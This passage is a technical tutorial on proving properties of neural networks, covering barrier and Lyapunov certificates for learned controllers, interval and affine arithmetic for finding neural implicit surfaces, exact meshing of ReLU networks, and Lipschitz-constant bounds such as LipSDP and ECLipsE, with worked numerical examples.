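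This argument doesn't require solving the differential equation. Suppose the system in the example starts with |x| ≤ 0.9 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1.2, and let B(x) = x² − 1. B is zero only at x = ±1, where it changes at the rate 2x(x − 2 tanh(x)) ≈ −1.05. Since the rate is negative at both points, these two evaluations prove safety for all time. With more state variables, the zero set of B is usually a curve or a surface, and the proof needs enclosures.

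The inequality has to be strict. With B(x) = x³ and dx/dt = 1, the rate at x = 0 is exactly zero, and the trajectory passes straight through. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use a condition that avoids this problem by covering the whole safe region. With their signs reversed to match the ones here, it is

∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ −α · B(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0, for some α > 0.

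B may now rise inside the safe region, but it must slow down as it approaches zero. The product e^(αt) · b(t) never increases, so b(t) ≤ b(0) · e^(−αt), which stays negative if b(0) is negative. (A trajectory that starts exactly at B = 0 needs a further assumption, such as a nonzero gradient there.)

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, but the safe region is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore enclose it in a box and use the verifier to prove that, for every x in the box, either B(x) > 0 or the inequality holds. Branch and bound can verify each small piece of the box with whichever of the two bounds succeeds.

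### Jumping over zero

Many models move in steps, x → g(x), partly because digital controllers do. The intermediate value theorem then gives nothing, because there is no trajectory between one state and the next. Take the same system in crude steps of length 3.8:

g(x) = x + 3.8 · (x − 2 tanh(x)).

From x = 1, the next state is about −0.99, so B goes from 0 to −0.02. By symmetry, the same happens from x = −1, so every step from the zero set leads back inside. But from x = 0.7, the next state is about −1.23, which is unsafe, and B goes from −0.51 to +0.52 without ever being zero.

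A discrete-time proof needs B(g(x)) ≤ 0 at every x in the region where B(x) ≤ 0. Safety then follows by induction on the time steps. The example satisfies this condition with steps of length 1, because g(x) = 2x − 2 tanh(x) never decreases and goes from −0.48 to 0.48 on [−1, 1]. The verifier has more to check than in continuous time, because the region has one more dimension than its boundary, but B no longer has to be differentiable.

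### Proving that a system settles

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system returns to a target state x*. It satisfies V(x*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory except the one that rests at x*. It is usually compared to energy, which a pendulum with friction loses until it hangs still. In continuous time, the decrease condition is ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for x ≠ x*. In discrete time, Li and colleagues require V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) for some κ > 0. With κ = 0.1, V at least halves every seven steps.

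The region of attraction of x* is the set of states from which the system converges to x*. Proving that V decreases on a box does not show that the whole box lies in this region, because a trajectory can leave the box while V is still decreasing. However, if the set where V ≤ c lies entirely inside the box for some c > 0, the no-crossing argument applies with V − c as the barrier function, so no trajectory that starts in that set leaves it.

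The largest set {V < c} that fits inside the box can leave out much of it. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple example. Let g(x) = 0.9x in two dimensions, with V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and a box from −1 to 1 on each side. Every trajectory that starts in the square converges to the origin, but the largest set {V < c} inside the square is a disc with 79% of its area. In eight dimensions, the corresponding ball fills only 1.6% of the box.

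Yang and colleagues instead choose a level ρ and verify, for every x in the box, that

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) and g(x) is still in the box.

This proves convergence from every state in the box with V < ρ, including states up to the walls, and no longer requires V to decrease outside the certified region. For a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) with a six-dimensional state, Yang and colleagues always found counterexamples to the older condition on the whole box, but could prove the new one. In continuous time, Li and colleagues also require that f never point outward on the parts of the box's walls where V is at most the chosen level.

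### No margin at the target

At x* itself, V is zero and so is its rate of change. Both conditions hold there with equality, so the enclosures have no margin to work with. For V(x) = x² in the example, the rate of change is

2x² − 4x · tanh(x),

which is about −2x² near zero. On an interval [0, w], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2w², which is positive however small w is. On an interval [w, rw] close to zero, the upper bound is negative only if r is below √2. Covering the states from 0.01 to 1 therefore takes at least 14 pieces, going down to 0.0001 takes at least another 14, and no finite number of pieces reaches zero.

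The simplest remedy is to leave out a neighbourhood of the target. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) skip all states whose squared distance from the target is below some ε, and describe them as physically insignificant disturbances. For their inverted pendulum, which the controller has to balance upright, the final ε is 0.04, which gives a radius of 0.2 and allows a visible tilt of up to 11 degrees. The proof does not cover states within this radius, so the pendulum might settle at a slight angle or swing back and forth forever.

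Li and colleagues exclude a set of the form {V < c₁} instead of a ball. They prove that V decreases at a rate of at least κV between c₁ and a larger level c₂, so every trajectory starting in {V ≤ c₂} reaches {V ≤ c₁} within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there. This doesn't prove convergence to x*. A numerical tolerance similarly limits the guarantee. In one of their code examples, the verifier proves V(g(x)) − 0.9 · V(x) < 0.000001, which forces V to decrease only while V is at least 0.00001, so trajectories may end up anywhere below that level.

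An error in defining the excluded region can invalidate a proof. Wu, Clark and co-authors meant to verify a six-dimensional aircraft model on the box from −1 to 1, leaving out the states whose largest coordinate was below 0.1 in size. Yang and colleagues found that the code used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in size and covered only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the box. Once corrected, the code could not finish training a controller for this model.

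A local quadratic argument can close the gap at the target. Near x*, a smooth f is a linear function plus a remainder of size at most M · ‖x − x*‖². If the linear part is stable by itself, some quadratic V decreases under it at a rate of at least q · ‖x − x*‖² for some q > 0. The remainder changes that rate by at most a constant times ‖x − x*‖³, which is smaller once x is close enough. In the example, tanh(x) ≥ x − x³/3 for x ≥ 0, so the rate of change of x² is at most

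−2x² + (4/3) · x⁴.

This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1.22. Intervals can cover the states from 1.2 to 1.9, and together the two proofs establish convergence from every state in [−1.9, 1.9].

The argument needs bounded second derivatives, which a ReLU controller with a corner at the target does not have. If the learned V is not the quadratic function, one must also prove that {V ≤ c₁} lies inside a sublevel set of the quadratic on which the local argument holds. Otherwise, trajectories could stop at states that neither proof covers. The target x* must also be an equilibrium. A trained controller's output there is usually slightly off, so Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at x* and add the exact input that keeps the system at rest.

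### Training until the search finds no violation

For most systems nobody knows a good V in advance. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, found polynomial ones with a loop. A learner proposes a function, a verifier looks for a state that violates the conditions, and the learner uses that state to rule out candidates. Chang and colleagues applied the same kind of loop to networks, training V and the controller together. The training loss averages

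max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x) · f(x))

over sampled states and adds V(x*)². The constant function V = 0 has a loss of zero, so a perfect loss proves nothing. The solver dReal then searches for a state outside the excluded ball with V ≤ 0 or ∇V · f ≥ 0, and would reject V = 0 immediately. If it finds a state, that state joins the training data and the loop repeats. If it returns "no solution", the conditions hold throughout the region outside the ball. Since dReal gives delta-decisions, some of the states it returns may not be real violations, but as extra training samples they do no harm.

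In this work, V is a tanh network because the conditions involve its gradient. The controller is almost always linear, and training starts from the standard linear controller for the system near its target.

Calling a solver in every round is slow. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used mixed-integer programming to find violations. Yang and colleagues search by gradient ascent during training, which takes much less computation but can miss violations, and run α,β-CROWN after training to obtain the proof. They also construct V to be positive away from x* for any weights, so only the decrease needs to be verified. The final proof is essential because training can end with violations remaining. The first training stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), for example, stops once the rate of violations falls below 1% and the set of counterexamples stops growing.

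Some recent methods train the functions to be easier to verify. Li and colleagues describe certified training, in which the loss includes the verifier's lower bounds. The program divides the region into boxes, computes a lower bound on each, and adjusts the weights to raise negative bounds above zero. It splits the boxes where this fails. For a quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

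Another difficulty is choosing the training states. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), the region of attraction's share of the sampling box shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows, so random samples almost always miss it. The method therefore picks states using gradient steps and enlarges the box during training. *PolarNet* (2026) instead restricts the network so that the gradient of V is zero at only one point. A second such point would make ∇V · f zero there and violate the decrease condition.

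### Splitting curved neurons and products

The quantity ∇V · f contains products of network outputs, and the equations of motion often contain sines. A linear relaxation has to bound all of these. For sine on an interval where it curves downward, Li and colleagues use the straight line between the endpoints as the lower bound and a tangent as the upper one. For a product xy, the bounds come from multiplying distances to the ends of the ranges. If x ≥ a and y ≥ c, then (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, and so

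xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

The other pairs of endpoints give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. When x and y both range over [−1, 1], the product at x = y = 0 is 0, but the bounds there are −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x at zero reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5.

Li and colleagues split the input box along the side that matters most to the current bound, which they identify by multiplying each side's width by the size of its coefficient. For networks with many inputs, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends neuron splitting to curved functions with a method called GenBaB.

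Each split tightens the function's relaxation, though the function remains curved. On [0, π], for instance, the lower line for sine is 0, which is 1 too low at the peak. After a split at π/2, the largest error of the lower lines is 0.21.

The middle of the range isn't always the best place to cut, so GenBaB works out good cutting points before verification starts. For many possible ranges, it finds the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the cut, and stores it in a table. Building the table took one to two minutes for networks with sigmoid, tanh or sine activations and about 13 minutes for more complex ones.

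GenBaB also has to decide which neuron to split. Recomputing the full bound for every candidate would take too long, so during its first pass the program stores a pair of linear bounds for each neuron in terms of the network's input. To estimate the final bound after a split, it updates only the relaxation directly after that neuron and then substitutes the stored bounds, without passing through the earlier layers again.

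Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers, using 100 hard cases for each network. For a small sine network, α,β-CROWN proved 4 cases without splitting, and GenBaB proved 60. Splitting with an older rule for choosing neurons, and cutting their ranges in the middle, proved only 9. Replacing that rule raised the number to 56, and optimising the cutting points raised it to 60. The gain was smaller for a tanh network of the same size, from 25 to 49. On a benchmark about running electric power plants, whose constraints contain sines and products, GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 properties, and the other had a counterexample. None of these networks controls a moving system, and the controller proofs by Yang and colleagues split the input box rather than neurons.

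### Systems verified, and what the proofs assume

The table gives the number of state variables, the region examined and the time taken by the final verification. For Chang and colleagues, the time is instead that of the search for violations, presumably in seconds, though they give no unit.

| System | Variables | Region examined | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | radius 6 | 0.6 s | Chang and colleagues |
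| Vehicle following a path | 2 | radius 0.8 | 0.2 s | Chang and colleagues |
| Two-link robot | 4 | radius 0.5 | 458 s | Chang and colleagues |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | ±12 | 33 s | Yang and colleagues |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | ±0.31 to ±1.26 | 94 s | Yang and colleagues |
| Quadrotor | 6 | ±0.75 to ±4 | 1.1 hours | Yang and colleagues |
| Quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | ±0.05 to ±0.63 | 8.9 hours | Yang and colleagues |

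The two-link result is weaker than it looks because Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal. They did the same for a six-variable aircraft model. Yang and colleagues also mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems with this work beyond two dimensions.

The largest of these systems, with eight variables, is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must keep a constant height. Its controller does not receive the true state, so a second network estimates it from six distance measurements. The proof therefore covers four variables for the motion and four for the errors in the estimates. The controller has two layers of eight neurons, and V is quadratic. This suggests that the number of state variables is a bigger obstacle than the size of the networks, and Yang and colleagues call the dimensions they reached moderate.

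All the proofs concern a model of the system and assume that its equations of motion are known, including masses, lengths and friction. Yang and colleagues allow uncertainty only in the initial state, with no wind or sensor noise. A proof in discrete time also doesn't cover what the aircraft does between steps.

Li and colleagues give a condition that allows for disturbances. Suppose that a disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step, so that

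V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) + ν.

If V(x) ≤ ρ and ν ≤ κρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the state stays in the region provided it also stays in the box. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the disturbance may add at most 0.1 to V per step. The same calculation covers bounded errors in the model, but the bound has to come from measurements of the real system. V no longer has to go to zero under such disturbances, so the proof shows that the drone stays near its target but not that it comes to rest there.

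## Surfaces defined by where a network is zero

The zero set of a barrier function separates safe states from unsafe ones. In computer graphics, the zero set of a network can represent the surface of an object. A neural implicit surface is defined by a network f that maps the coordinates of a point in space to a number, by convention negative inside the object and positive outside. The surface is the set of points where f = 0. Since f is continuous, every path from inside to outside crosses this surface, whatever the weights are. But a program that searches for the surface can still miss it. A missed sign change can cause a renderer to show a hole in a solid wall or a motion planner to steer a robot into the wall.

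### Stepping along a ray

To draw an image, a renderer sends a ray from the camera through each pixel and looks for the first point where the ray meets the surface. The simplest method moves along the ray in equal steps until the score changes sign. *Synchronized-tracing of implicit surfaces* (2023) notes that small steps take a long time and large ones miss details. For example, if the ray enters and leaves a thin plate within one step, the score is positive at both ends of the step, so the renderer finds no sign change.

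Sphere tracing, which John Hart published in 1996, uses the score to choose the step size. It is designed for signed distance functions, which are scores whose size equals the distance to the surface. If the score at a point is 2, no part of the surface is closer than 2 units, so the program can move 2 units along the ray without crossing the surface. It then evaluates the score again and repeats.

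For example, the sphere of radius 1 around the origin is the set of points where f(p) = ‖p‖ − 1 is zero. A ray that starts at (−3, 0.6, 0) and runs parallel to the first axis meets the sphere after 2.2 units. The program's first four steps along the ray are 2.059, 0.116, 0.020 and 0.004 units long, and they end within 0.001 of the surface.

*First-Hit Photoconsistency for Neural Surface Reconstruction* (2026) gives the standard proof that stepping along a ray by the absolute value of the score at each point converges to the first zero, for any f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Let t* be the distance along the ray to that zero, and let s be the score at the current point. The basic certificate |s|/L with L = 1 rules out any zero closer than |s|, so a step of length |s| never goes past t*. The distances covered never decrease and never exceed t*, so they converge, and the steps shrink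 to zero. Since each step has length |s|, the score at the limit is zero by continuity. The limit must be t* because there is no earlier zero.

How quickly the steps approach the surface depends on the angle at which the ray hits it. In the example, the score falls by 0.8 per unit of distance near the surface, so each step removes about 80% of the remaining distance. If the ray only grazes the sphere, the score levels off as it reaches zero, and getting within 0.001 of the point of contact takes about 2,000 steps.

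### When the score exceeds the true distance

Sphere tracing is safe if the score is smaller than the true distance, because the steps are then shorter than necessary, but it can fail if the score is larger. A network learns a distance function from sampled distances, often with an extra loss term that pushes the length of the gradient towards 1. Neither the sampled distances nor the loss term limits the error between the samples.

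For example, suppose a wall 0.02 thick stands at a distance of 1 from the camera, and the network's score at the camera is 1.03, which is 3% too high. The first step ends 0.01 behind the wall. The score there is positive, so the program continues and leaves the wall out of the image. The same error is less dangerous with a thicker wall, because the step would end inside it and the program could detect the mistake from the negative score.

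Dividing the score by its Lipschitz constant would restore the guarantee, but Sharp and Jacobson found that the usual bounds on this constant are around 100,000, even for networks that fit a distance function well. If the score were a perfect distance before the division, each step would cover only 1/100,000 of the remaining distance, and reducing that distance from 1 to 0.001 would take about 690,000 steps. *First-Hit Photoconsistency for Neural Surface Reconstruction* avoids this problem by using a network whose constant is at most 1, though Sharp and Jacobson warn that architectures with a known constant may reproduce surfaces less faithfully.

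Some networks, such as occupancy networks, only classify points as inside or outside a shape, so the size of their score is a poor measure of distance to the surface.

### Affine arithmetic

Sharp and Jacobson instead compute an enclosure of the score on a whole segment of the ray. If the enclosure excludes zero, the segment contains no surface and the program can skip it. Otherwise the program tries a shorter segment. This works for any network whose layers can each be bounded, even one with random weights.

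Affine arithmetic reduces the dependency problem of plain intervals by writing each quantity as

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + x_N ε_N,

where each ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. This is the zonotope representation that some ACAS Xu verifiers use. The quantity x lies within |x₁| + … + |x_N| of its centre x₀. The rules are as follows:

- To add two quantities, add their centres and add the coefficients of each ε.
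- To multiply by a constant, multiply the centre and every coefficient by it.
- To apply an activation, replace it with a line αx + β. If the line is off by at most γ over the range of x, add γ times a new unknown.

The rules for addition and multiplication are exact. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, Sharp and Jacobson use α = u/(u − l) and β = γ = −αl/2.

Consider a ray along which the score at distance t is

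f = 2 · ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(2t − 3) + 0.5,

and the segment from t = 1 to t = 3. On this segment t = 2 + ε₁, so the inputs of the two neurons are 1 + ε₁ and 1 + 2ε₁. The first is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ranges from −1 to 3, which gives α = 0.75 and β = γ = 0.375, and so

ReLU(2t − 3) = 1.125 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.375ε₂.

Putting these together,

f = 2 + 2ε₁ − (1.125 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.375ε₂) + 0.5 = 1.375 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.375ε₂.

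The score therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.25, which proves that the segment contains no surface. The true range is 0.5 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] − [0, 3] + 0.5 = [−2.5, 4.5], which includes zero and so cannot rule out a surface.

For the second neuron alone, affine arithmetic gives a worse range than interval arithmetic, −0.75 to 3 instead of 0 to 3. Its advantage comes from the subtraction, where most of the 2ε₁ cancels. In a real network, every layer adds and subtracts dozens of related quantities, and interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation.

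This method takes more computation because each ReLU with an undecided sign adds an unknown that all later layers must include. In a network with eight layers of 32 neurons, this can multiply the computation by more than 200. Sharp and Jacobson therefore also tested versions that reduce the computation by merging some of the unknowns into a single error term, which can no longer cancel.

Their benchmark used ten shapes and networks with seven hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained as distance functions or as occupancy networks. For each method, they measured the largest region size at which it could rule out a zero of the network in at least half of the randomly placed regions. The table gives each method's compute relative to evaluating the network at one point, and its ray-casting time relative to the fastest method.

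| Method | Cost per segment | Segment length | Box volume (millionths) | Ray-casting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.4 | 0.011 | under 1 | 34.3 |
| Intervals with slope bounds | 3.8 | 0.165 | 42 | 2.2 |
| Affine, input unknowns only | 4.7 | 0.306 | 267 | 1.0 |
| Affine, some unknowns added per layer | 29.3 | 0.351 | 664 | 58.3 |
| Affine, largest unknowns only | 70.9 | 0.513 | 906 | 9.7 |
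| Affine, all unknowns | 95.3 | 0.821 | 3,499 | 8.4 |

Interval arithmetic takes half as much computation per segment as the fastest affine version, but its segments are 28 times shorter. Keeping all the unknowns gives the longest segments, but for rays the gain doesn't justify the extra computation. For three-dimensional boxes, Sharp and Jacobson generally recommend keeping all the unknowns, because this allows larger boxes to be discarded, which leaves much less space to search.

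All these methods work forwards from the input. Backward methods such as CROWN often give much tighter bounds with moderately more computation, according to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). That paper is about controlled systems, but the same bounds apply to any network score, so they might also speed up surface searches.

### Locating the surface to within a tolerance

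The ray-casting program makes the next segment 1.5 times longer if it can exclude zero on the current one, and half as long if it can't. It also evaluates the score a small distance δ ahead and reports a hit if the sign has changed. If it can neither exclude zero nor find a sign change, it moves forward by δ. It can therefore miss a part of the object only if the ray crosses that part in less than δ. Sharp and Jacobson set δ to 0.001 for objects that fit in a sphere of radius 1.

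To find the whole surface, the program starts with a box around the object. It discards every box on which the enclosure excludes zero and cuts the others in half across their widest side. It stops cutting a box once the box's diagonal is shorter than δ and the program has found points on its faces where the network is positive and others where it is negative. By the intermediate value theorem, such a box contains part of the surface. When the search finishes, every point of the surface inside the original box lies in one of the remaining boxes, and every point in those boxes is within δ of the surface. The proof doesn't determine the shape of the surface inside a remaining box, which could contain two separate sheets or a small tunnel.

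The search may not finish if the score touches zero without changing sign. No box around such a point contains points of both signs, and no enclosure excludes zero, so the program keeps cutting. A very thin part of the object can also delay the search if every tested point falls outside it. Limiting the number of cuts makes the program stop but leaves these boxes unresolved. The guarantee also does not account for rounding errors. Sharp and Jacobson tested their code on a million random regions and found no violation of the bounds beyond rounding, but this is not a proof.

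The same search can prove that two objects do not collide. The program discards a box as soon as either object's score is positive throughout it. If no boxes remain, the objects share no points. In one example this took 80 milliseconds, whereas a grid of samples with the same accuracy would need 5.3 billion evaluations. If the objects touch at a single point, the boxes around that point remain unresolved.

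Discarding empty boxes also speeds up marching cubes, the standard way of turning an implicit surface into a mesh of triangles. Marching cubes evaluates the score on a grid and places triangles between neighbouring grid points where the score has opposite signs. Sharp and Jacobson extracted 4.9 million triangles in 4.1 seconds, while just evaluating the full grid would have taken 39 seconds. The mesh is the same as the one from the full grid, so it still misses details that fit between the grid points.

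### Exact surfaces from ReLU networks

A ReLU network is affine on each of its regions, so its surface generally consists of flat polygons, and a program can compute their corners exactly. Lei and Jia (2020), in *Analytic Marching*, introduced an algorithm for this. It is easiest to follow in two dimensions, where the polygons become line segments. Take

f(x, y) = 2 · ReLU(x) − x + 2 · ReLU(y) − y − 1 = |x| + |y| − 1.

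The algorithm starts from a point on the zero set, such as (0.5, 0.5). Both neurons are on at this point, so f = x + y − 1 throughout its region, and the zero set there is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). At (0, 1) the first neuron switches off. In the next region f = −x + y − 1, and the zero set continues from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Two more regions complete the diamond. In three dimensions, the piece of the zero set in each region is a polygon. The algorithm computes its corners and crosses each edge by switching the corresponding neuron.

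*Learning and Meshing from Deep Implicit Surface Networks* (Lei, Jia and Ma, 2021) proves that the polygons join up to form exactly the network's surface, provided that the surface is closed and no two regions have affine maps that are multiples of each other. But the algorithm only reaches polygons connected to a starting point, so it misses any separate piece of the object that has no starting point on it. Lei and colleagues used 1,024 starting points in their timing tests, which makes a missing piece less likely but doesn't rule it out.

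Finding points on the surface is another use of the intermediate value theorem. On occupancy networks, gradient descent and sphere tracing never reached the surface, while bisection between a point inside and a point outside always did, in about 22 rounds.

The running time depends on the network rather than on a chosen resolution, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of layers. For networks with six layers of 60 neurons, the average mesh had 294,000 triangles. In a comparison on new shapes with networks of this size, Lei and colleagues' method took 1.7 to 2.6 seconds per object, including a step that merges most of the triangles. The ordinary version of marching cubes, which does not discard empty boxes, took 139 to 169 seconds on a grid with 512 points per side and was about as accurate. Merging triangles makes the mesh easier to handle but no longer exact.

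*Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) removes the need for starting points by computing all the regions in a box. The program adds the neurons one at a time. If a neuron's input has opposite signs at the two ends of an existing edge, the program splits the edge at the exact zero. It handles millions of pieces in seconds but becomes impractical above eight dimensions. This method, too, assumes that no neuron's input is exactly zero at an existing corner.

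Neither algorithm applies directly to networks with smooth activations, but Sharp and Jacobson's search with boxes does. *Polyhedral Complex Derivation from Piecewise Trilinear Networks* (2024) extends Berzins's method to networks that first look up their input in a grid of learned values. These networks produce curved surfaces, which a mesh of flat polygons cannot match exactly.

### Nearest points

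Physical simulations often need the point on a surface that is nearest to a given position. For an exact distance function, one finds it by moving from x by a distance of f(x) against the gradient. Pei (2026), in *Witnessed Boolean Contracts*, proves that this can fail badly even when the score has the right sign everywhere and is almost exactly right. For example, let

f(x, y) = x · (1 + 0.001 · sin(10,000y)).

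The score is zero exactly on the line x = 0, and its absolute value is always within 0.1% of the true distance to that line. At (1, 0) the score is exactly 1, but its gradient is (1, 10) instead of (1, 0). The formula therefore gives a nearest point of about (0.90, −1.00), while the true one is (0, 0). The estimate is 1.34 away from the true nearest point, farther than the starting point, which is 1 away.

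A certificate for nearest points therefore has to bound the error of the gradient as well. Pei gives one for the union of two solids, where the union's score is the smaller of the two solids' scores. The certificate also checks that the nearest point on one solid is not hidden inside the other, and returns "Unknown" if any check fails. In tests on combinations of spheres, capsules and rings, it certified 87,469 of 96,000 points, all correctly. Without the check for hidden points, it accepted 75 points incorrectly. Bounding the gradient error was easy because these shapes have known formulas. For a trained network, another program would have to supply that bound.

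Sharp and Jacobson avoid the gradient by searching their tree of boxes for the nearest one that contains part of the surface. The search took 70 milliseconds per point on average, compared with 22 seconds for a dense grid of samples.

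## How fast a trained network's output can change

The certificate |s|/L and sphere tracing both need an upper bound on L, the Lipschitz constant of the trained network. The usual bounds can be far too high, as they were for Sharp and Jacobson's shape networks. Tighter bounds exist but take more computation, and under standard assumptions no method can be both exact and fast for every network.

### Multiplying the layers

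An affine map Wx + b increases distances by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. The bias b shifts all points equally, so it plays no part. If a layer f has constant L₁ and the next layer g has constant L₂, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − y‖.

Applying this to every layer, with activations whose slope never exceeds 1, gives the product bound

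L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖.

The product bound is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layers have already stretched. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give a two-layer example in which the bound is far too large. The first layer computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the second computes z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, while the product bound is 1,000,000. For larger networks, they cite overestimates ranging from a factor of 100 to more than 10^20.

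The small network f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) − 0.2 is a milder case. Its first-layer weights are 2 and 1, with norm √5, and its output weights are 1 and −1, with norm √2. The product of the norms is √10 ≈ 3.16, while the slope of f is never steeper than 1.

The product bound, like an interval enclosure, depends on how the network is written. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and multiplying its outgoing weights by c leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged. But the norms change, and Kuang and colleagues show that a bad choice of c can make the bound arbitrarily large. They also searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer digit classifier of width 100. The search took 31 seconds and lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method, reached 17.88 but took 4 minutes and 46 seconds.

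Rescaling the weights would change a tanh network, but the rescaled product is still a valid bound for the original network. The calculation uses only the neuron's slope, and multiplying and dividing that slope by c does not change it. In the small tanh network, the best rescaling lowers the bound from 3.16 to 3.

### Using the fact that activations never decrease

Both tanh neurons rise when x rises, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. A bound of 3 allows for one neuron rising while the other falls, which can't happen. LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and co-authors published in 2019, uses this observation to prove a bound.

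Suppose x moves by h, the first neuron's output moves by u and the second's by v. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between 0 and 2h, and v between 0 and h. As inequalities,

u(u − 2h) ≤ 0 and v(v − h) ≤ 0.

The score moves by u − v. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

4h² − (u − v)² = (2h − u − v)² + 2v² − 2u(u − 2h) − 4v(v − h).

No term on the right can be negative, so (u − v)² ≤ 4h², and the Lipschitz constant is at most 2.

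The factors 2 and 4 in front of the two constraints are called multipliers. LipSDP uses one multiplier for each neuron and searches for the values that give the smallest provable L. In a large network, the leftover expression (here the two squares) is a quadratic form in the changes of all the inputs and neurons, and the proof is valid if this form is never negative. Finding the best values under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem for which general solvers exist. Using a single multiplier for each layer is faster but less accurate. In the example, it gives 2.08.

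No choice of multipliers can prove a bound below 2, because u = 2h and v = 0 satisfy both constraints. These values would require the first neuron to be steepest where the second is flat, which can't happen in f because both are steepest at x = 0. But tanh(2x) − tanh(x + 10) has the same weights, and its slope at x = 0 is almost 2. LipSDP ignores biases, so its bound has to hold for both networks.

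Kuang and colleagues stress this weakness, which can be extreme for sine neurons. The function sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but the product bound and LipSDP both give 2 because the slopes of sine range from −1 to 1. Kuang and colleagues also prove that for ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer, changing only the biases can move the true Lipschitz constant between 0 and a value proportional to the number of neurons.

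### One layer at a time

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and the solving time rises steeply with depth. Most of the matrix is zero, however, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. ECLipsE (2024) uses this to eliminate the layers one by one, much as one solves linear equations by eliminating variables. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, it starts with the identity matrix M₀ and computes

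Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ · Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ

for each hidden layer, where Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers. Each Mᵢ carries forward everything that the later layers need from the earlier ones. If every Mᵢ is positive definite (its quadratic form is positive for every nonzero vector), then L² is at most the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ. In the example, the multipliers on this scale are 1/2 and 1, which are the earlier 2 and 4 divided by L² = 4. The formula again gives L = 2.

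For given multipliers, this elimination does not loosen the bound. But ECLipsE sets each layer's multipliers without accounting for layers beyond the next one, while LipSDP sets them all together, so ECLipsE's bound can be looser in deep networks. However, ECLipsE's running time grows only linearly with depth. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer and calculates it with a formula, so it needs no solver. The table compares the bounds for the tanh network.

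| Method | Bound on the slope |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3.16 |
| Product after the best rescaling | 3.00 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.35 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 2.08 |
| LipSDP or ECLipsE, one multiplier per neuron | 2.00 |
| True constant | 1.00 |

### Restricting the inputs

All these bounds hold for every possible input, which is more than a certificate around one input requires. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound the slope within a ball of radius r around a chosen input. The method works through the network as follows:

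1. Evaluate the network at the centre of the ball and record the input of every neuron.
2. Bound how fast each neuron's input can change. In the first layer, this is the length of the neuron's weight vector. In later layers, it follows from the matrix M of the layer before.
3. Multiply that rate by r to get the range of the neuron's input over the ball.
4. Replace the slope limits 0 and 1 by the smallest and largest slopes of the activation on that range.
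5. Choose the layer's multipliers using these narrower limits, compute its matrix M, and move on to the next layer.

(For tanh, the formula that Xu and Sivaranjani print for the largest slope is correct only if the range excludes zero. On [−1, 2], it gives 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1. Their experiments use other activations.)

In the tanh network, the score at x = 2 is about −0.165. With L = 3 the certified radius was 0.055, and LipSDP's bound of 2 raises it to 0.082. On the interval from 1.33 to 2.67 (radius 0.67), the narrower slope limits give a bound of 0.244. Dividing 0.165 by 0.244 gives slightly more than 0.67, so the interval contains no zeros. The nearest zero is 0.99 away from x = 2.

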